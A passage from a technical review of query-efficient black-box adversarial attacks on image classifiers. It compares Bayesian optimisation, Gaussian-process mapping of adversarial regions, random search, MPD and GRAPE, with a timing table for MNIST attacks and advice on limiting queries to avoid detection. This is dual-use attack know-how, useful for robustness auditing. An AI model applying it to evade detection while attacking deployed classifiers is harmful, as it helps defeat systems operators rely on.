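Tariolle and Yger found that early targeting made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On the robust ResNet-50, for most of the 50 images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or used its whole query budget without succeeding. It succeeded after more than 100 iterations on only 9 or 10 images. A more efficient search can save queries on those images, but it can't help where no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget.

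Someone auditing a network may want many different adversarial examples from a limited number of queries. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, therefore use a Gaussian process to map the whole region of adversarial inputs. Their method queries points on the region's estimated edge, points inside it, and random points used only to measure and correct the Gaussian process's errors. On one artificial function with 100 inputs, reserving 50 of 650 queries for random points doubled the map's F1 score, from 0.16 to 0.32. (A score of 1 means the map matches the region exactly.) Gibson and colleagues also report that, on ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers, their method produced more representative sets of attacks than NES or the attack of Ru and colleagues.

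### When saving queries is worth the computation

Fitting the Gaussian process becomes slow as results accumulate, and choosing each query takes further computation. Suwandi and Yin timed their MNIST attacks on one workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Method | Average queries | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 51 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 1,810 |
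| MPD | 827 | 251 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 94 |

Random search finished first, because a query to a small network on the same machine takes almost no time. If each query took longer, as it would over the internet, GRAPE would overtake random search at about 0.025 extra seconds per query. Plain Bayesian optimisation would need about 4.6 extra seconds per query, since it saves fewer than 400 queries and adds nearly half an hour of computation. (The query count for random search is doubtful. With a limit of 2,000, no set of results can average 1,971 and have the reported standard deviation of 498.)

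Like Ru and colleagues, Zhang and Yu recommend Bayesian optimisation when queries are a much greater burden than computation, but they also recommend it when the main concern is the risk of detection. They suggest using Bayesian optimisation to find a first adversarial example, then a gradient-estimating attack to shrink the perturbation. A developer testing a network on their own machine can easily make thousands of queries, and Parsimonious or Bandits may then succeed on more images.
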